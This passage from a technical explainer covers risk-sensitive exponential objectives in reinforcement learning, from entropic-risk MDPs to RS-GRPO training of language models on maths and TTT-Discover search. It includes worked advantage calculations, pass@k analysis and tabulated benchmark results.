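The experiments also compared algorithms that probably use their samples inefficiently, such as REINFORCE without a baseline. Exponential weights can speed up such an algorithm even if the best possible algorithm would need more samples for the exponential objective than for the mean. In Cart-Pole, the product in the table above is only 0.1 at β = −0.001. At β = −0.1 it is 10, so a fast learning curve at that setting is stronger evidence about Cart-Pole than about the objective.

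*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* reports a different result from a small test with random transitions. The test used RiverSwim, a row of eight states with a small, easily reached reward at one end and a large reward at the other. The learner had between 10 and 100 samples of each state and action. Across 1,000 runs per setting, it needed more samples to come within a given distance of the best value at β = −1 than at β = 0, and many more at β = −1.25 than at −1. Each distance is measured from the best value for that β, as in the bounds.

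To check a claim of fast risk-averse learning, a reader can calculate how high the failure probability could be given the training data. If N episodes contain no failure, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. After 2,000 episodes that all returned 20, the mean return is then at least 19.97, provided that no return can be below 0. But at β = −0.5, J_β could still be as low as 12.9. Raising this lower bound to 19.87 takes about a million such episodes, unless the user knows the failure probability from another source.

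## Using a risk-seeking objective to find rare high rewards

With a positive β, rare successes can dominate the objective instead of rare failures. This may help when training starts from a policy that usually finds a decent answer but seldom the best one. Pretrained language models are the main example. They can solve many mathematics problems before any reinforcement learning, but most of their attempts at each problem use the same few approaches. Ordinary training tends to reinforce those approaches, and the model may stop producing others.

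### Pass@1 and pass@k

In this setting, an episode is usually one answer to one prompt. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers is. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's prompts. A model that always solves half the prompts and never solves the rest scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@32. A model that has a 10% chance of solving each prompt on any attempt scores 10% on pass@1 and 97% on pass@32.

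Researchers estimate pass@k from a group of more than k answers. *ROAM-GRPO* (2026) gives the usual unbiased estimate, which is the share of possible k-answer sets from the group that include a correct answer. If one of 16 answers is correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 25%.

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer among the k attempts. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@1024 of 64%.

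The standard training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. In *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO made a model much more reliable, raising its average accuracy from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the training data. However, it did not clearly change pass@64, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. On the 100 problems used for this measure, pass@64 was 98.0% before training and between 95.7% and 96.7% after it.

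### The advantage in RS-GRPO

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace the average reward for each prompt with J_β at a positive β. They call the method risk-sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO). Each answer's weight, called its "advantage", is the same normalised exponential weight as for whole episodes, with m now the average of exp(βr) over the group of answers to one prompt:

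Aᵢ = (1/β)(exp(βrᵢ)/m − 1).

The reward arrives only at the end of an answer, so there are no past rewards to account for.

With 16 answers and β = 2, a correct answer contributes e² = 7.39 to the average, m, and a wrong one contributes 1. If one answer is correct, m is (7.39 + 15)/16 = 1.40, and the correct answer's advantage is (7.39/1.40 − 1)/2 = 2.14.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Correct answer, β = 0 | Correct answer, β = 2 | Wrong answer, β = 0 | Wrong answer, β = 2 |
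|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 2.14 | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.94 | −0.43 |

A rare success on a hard prompt therefore counts more than twice as much as in ordinary training, and a rare mistake on an easy prompt counts less than half as much. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero at any β, so the method can amplify rare successes only when the model already produces some.

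### Right-or-wrong rewards

Within each row of the table, moving from β = 0 to β = 2 multiplies all the advantages by the same factor: 2.28, 0.76 or 0.46. The reason is that with rewards of 0 and 1, the objective for a single prompt depends only on the accuracy p:

J_β = (1/β) log(1 + p(exp(β) − 1)).

This rises with p for every β, positive or negative, so β cannot change which of two policies is better on that prompt. Its gradient is the gradient of p times

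(exp(β) − 1) / (β(1 + p(exp(β) − 1))).

When β is positive, the factor is larger for prompts with low accuracy, so β only changes the relative weight of prompts. Even this effect depends on taking the logarithm separately for each prompt. With a single logarithm of the average over all prompts and answers, J_β would depend only on overall accuracy, and β would not change the relative weights.

Other methods weight the gradient of p differently. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO in its original form, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, roughly maximises the arcsine of √p. Direct training on pass@k uses the weight k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, approximately maximises log p, which has the weight 1/p. The table shows each weight relative to its value for a prompt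 with 50% accuracy.

| Objective | Accuracy 1/16 | Accuracy 1/2 | Accuracy 15/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 2.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| J_β at β = 2 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| J_β at β = 8 | 7.96 | 1 | 0.534 |
| log p | 8 | 1 | 0.533 |
| Pass@4 | 6.6 | 1 | 0.002 |

At β = 8, the exponential objective is already almost the same as log p for these prompts. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, as β grows, β times the gradient of J_β tends to the gradient of log p. *RL2ML* (2026) writes the gradient of log p as the sum of the pass@k gradients for all k, each divided by k. This explains why a large β should improve pass@k even though k does not appear in the objective.

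### Graded rewards and the bandit experiment

When rewards can take more than two values, β can change which answers rank highest under the objective. Suppose one way of writing a program always scores 0.6, and another scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.2 otherwise. The second has a mean of 0.44. Its J_β is 0.59 at β = 2, just below the safe option's 0.6, and 0.72 at β = 4, well above it.

Jiang and colleagues show how this can help on a bandit problem, in which the agent makes a single choice among 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action pays 1.0, but the policy starts out concentrated on another that pays 0.6. With β = 0 and other values below 4, training settled on the reward of 0.6. With β of 4 or more, it reached 1.0, although convergence was slower at the largest values.

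They support this with three lemmas about a single update of a policy with one parameter per action:

1. If some action's reward lies strictly between the best and the worst, there are starting policies from which ordinary training makes the best action less likely.
2. For any starting policy, a large enough β makes the best action more likely.
3. Beyond some β, the improvement shrinks as β increases further.

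A bandit with three actions shows all three effects. The actions give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy picks them with probabilities of 1%, 89% and 10%. The average update to an action's parameter is proportional to the action's advantage times its probability. In ordinary training, the middle action's advantage is only 0.056, but the policy picks it so often that its parameter rises 11 times as much as the best action's.

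| β | Change in the best action's probability after one update |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.4% |
| 2 | −1.4% |
| 4 | +0.2% |
| 8 | +3.9% |
| 16 | +10% |
| 100 | +1.8% |

These are relative changes at a learning rate of 1. At β = 8, the middle action's advantage is negative, so training discourages it. The slowdown at very large β comes from the factor 1/β in the advantage. A higher learning rate could offset the slowdown but would not remove the noise. A group of 16 samples contains the best action only 15% of the time, and a large β also reduces the effective sample size.

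The best policy in these bandits always picks the action with reward 1, whatever the value of β, so the risk-seeking objective helps only by changing the course of training. The bandits and the first lemma do not explain results with right-or-wrong rewards, where no reward lies between the best and the worst. With such rewards, ordinary updates to a policy with separate parameters for each answer always make correct answers more likely. Any benefit from the risk-seeking objective must then come from how it divides training effort between prompts that share a network.

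### Results on mathematics benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues trained five language models with right-or-wrong rewards and tested them on six sets of competition problems. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 at β = 2 for the runs that have both averages for every method.

| Model and training problems | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
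| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 4.9 / 28.7 | 23.7 / 41.8 | 24.8 / 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO improved pass@32 by 1.6 to 5.0 points in these runs, and pass@1 stayed level or rose by up to 2.6 points. The consistency across models is encouraging, but five of the six test sets contain only 30 or 40 problems. The smallest model's gain of 4.5 points amounts to solving about eight more of the roughly 160 problems in those five sets.

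The other two models show the limits of the method. With Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO lowered the average pass@32 from 27.9% to 21.0%, and RS-GRPO recovered part of the loss. On AIME 2024, for example, pass@32 was 31.0% before training, 25.9% after GRPO and 29.2% after RS-GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B, pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 25.0% after GRPO and 33.7% after RS-GRPO. In a separate test at β = 8 with up to 1,024 answers per problem, RS-GRPO overtook the untrained versions of the two Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B, but not those of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama when k was large.

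They also compared β = 0, 2, 4 and 8 on the two Qwen2.5-Math models. As β increased, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward rose more slowly. Positive β improved pass@32 by about 5 points, and β = 2 best balanced pass@32 with pass@1. With the 7B model, RS-GRPO at least occasionally solved some prompts that GRPO never solved (8% of all prompts), while the reverse was true for 3%. But it also occasionally failed on some prompts that GRPO always solved (3%), while the reverse was true for 1%.

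### Simpler and stronger weightings

Training directly on pass@k gave pass@32 results similar to or better than those of RS-GRPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the DeepMath problems, two such methods reached 51.0% and 49.8%, compared with 48.3% for RS-GRPO. Their pass@1 was lower, at 26.2% and 26.3%, compared with 28.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower pass@1 to the vanishing weights that pass@k training gives to easy prompts.

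*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers an explanation of why that matters. In its toy example, a model answers an easy prompt correctly 86% of the time and a hard one about 10% of the time, and an update that raises accuracy on one lowers it on the other. Training on pass@10 gives the hard prompt about 19 million times the weight of the easy one, so a single step raises pass@10 and lowers pass@1. At β = 2, the exponential objective would give the hard prompt only four times the weight.

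Sun and colleagues provide indirect evidence, since they tested not RS-GRPO but MaxRL, its close relative at large β. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO averaged 16.1% pass@1 and 32.6% pass@64 over five benchmarks, while MaxRL averaged 16.9% and 37.7%. Their own method, CurveRL, reached 17.1% and 39.9%. It weights each prompt by comparing the model's accuracy on it with the model's accuracy on other recent prompts, so the weights adapt as the model improves. Emphasising hard prompts seems to help, but the exponential formula is not the only way to do it and may not be the best.

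*Beyond the Mean* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises the expected number of attempts before the first correct answer, up to a limit. When the limit is high, the weight on a prompt approaches 1/p², which favours hard prompts more strongly than any β can. The paper reports better results than strong baselines on five mathematics benchmarks. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same loss of variety with another risk measure.

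### Discovery at test time

Risk-seeking is more clearly useful when the user needs one excellent solution and can discard the rest. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a language model on the single problem they want to solve, such as writing the fastest possible program for a graphics chip. Their method, TTT-Discover, has 50 training steps. At each step, the model writes 512 candidate solutions in eight groups of 64, and each group starts from a promising earlier solution. The algorithm then scores the candidates and updates the model with exponential weights.

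A fixed β worked poorly across tasks. Early in training, a few candidates may be far better than the rest, and a large β makes the updates unstable. Later, improvements are tiny, and the same β gives candidates nearly equal weights. TTT-Discover therefore chooses β separately for each group, so that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from equal weights is log 2. Giving equal weight to the best half of the candidates and none to the others would produce the same divergence. If the differences between scores become ten times smaller, β becomes ten times larger. Rescaling the rewards therefore leaves the weights unchanged, so the reward's units don't matter.

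A positive β can satisfy this condition only if fewer than half the candidates share the top score. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) states that exactly one such β exists whenever the rewards are not all equal. But if 10 of 16 answers are correct, even an infinite β gives a divergence of only 0.47, below log 2 = 0.69. TTT-Discover is designed for graded rewards, where such ties are less common.

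Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of the method on one chip-programming task, where the best human program took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adaptive β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adaptive β | No | 5,274 |
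| Average reward | No | 5,329 |

This is direct evidence for both the exponential objective and the adaptive β, although it comes from only the best program of each run on one task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might improve the weaker versions. Reusing earlier solutions made a larger difference than the objective. Without reuse, exponential training was barely better than ordinary training.

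Jiang and colleagues had less success changing β. They tried lowering it during training, switching to the average reward after an initial phase, and using larger values for harder prompts. None of these beat a fixed β of 2 on pass@1. Changing β may have helped less here because the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is always 1, so a fixed β does not lose its effect as the model improves. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026), which trains a model to find formulas that fit data, also uses a fixed value and reports that β = 4 without a KL penalty worked best.

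Later work raises doubts about how much the training itself contributes to discovery. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) compares TTT-Discover with a method that leaves the model unchanged and stores lessons and strategies in a memory. Both methods used Qwen3-8B to try to raise a bound for an autocorrelation inequality and lower one for a problem posed by Erdős.

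| Method | Autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | Erdős bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor memory | 0.944771 | 0.380957 |
| Training only | 0.9472 | 0.380932 |
| Memory only | 0.949248 | 0.380927 |

Adding training to the memory made both results worse. *CURIO* (2026) keeps the training but adds a reward for curiosity, which improved five of six mathematical and combinatorial results and tied on the sixth. Its runs of plain TTT-Discover on other models reached Erdős bounds between 0.380918 and 0.380995, all worse than the original record of 0.380876. Neither paper's comparison isolates the effect of the exponential objective, but both suggest that better exploration can matter as much as the choice of β.

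### The cost of seeking risk

A positive β does not protect against low returns. This does little harm in a search for one good program, where failed attempts only waste computing time, but it is a serious drawback for a robot or for a language model whose user sees a single answer.

Reward errors are a more general danger, because a mistakenly high score looks like a rare success. If a checker accepts one wrong answer out of 16, RS-GRPO at β = 2 reinforces it with a weight of 2.14, compared with 0.94 under a risk-neutral objective. With graded rewards, a positive β also favours answers whose scores have more random measurement error, because it rewards variance. The KL budget in TTT-Discover limits the damage by capping any one candidate in a group of 64 at about 31% of the tilted weight, though this is still about 20 times an equal share.

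An accurate score can also fail to measure what the user cares about. TTT-Discover found an algorithm for removing noise from gene-activity data that beat existing methods on a standard benchmark, partly through steps that directly optimised the benchmark's metric. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that such a score does not guarantee biological validity. Users should therefore recheck the highest-scoring solutions with a test not used in training, and repeat any noisy measurements.

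A risk-averse objective is more suitable when every answer has to be acceptable. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to improve the average reward of its worst responses, and lets the user choose after training what fraction of responses to treat as the worst.
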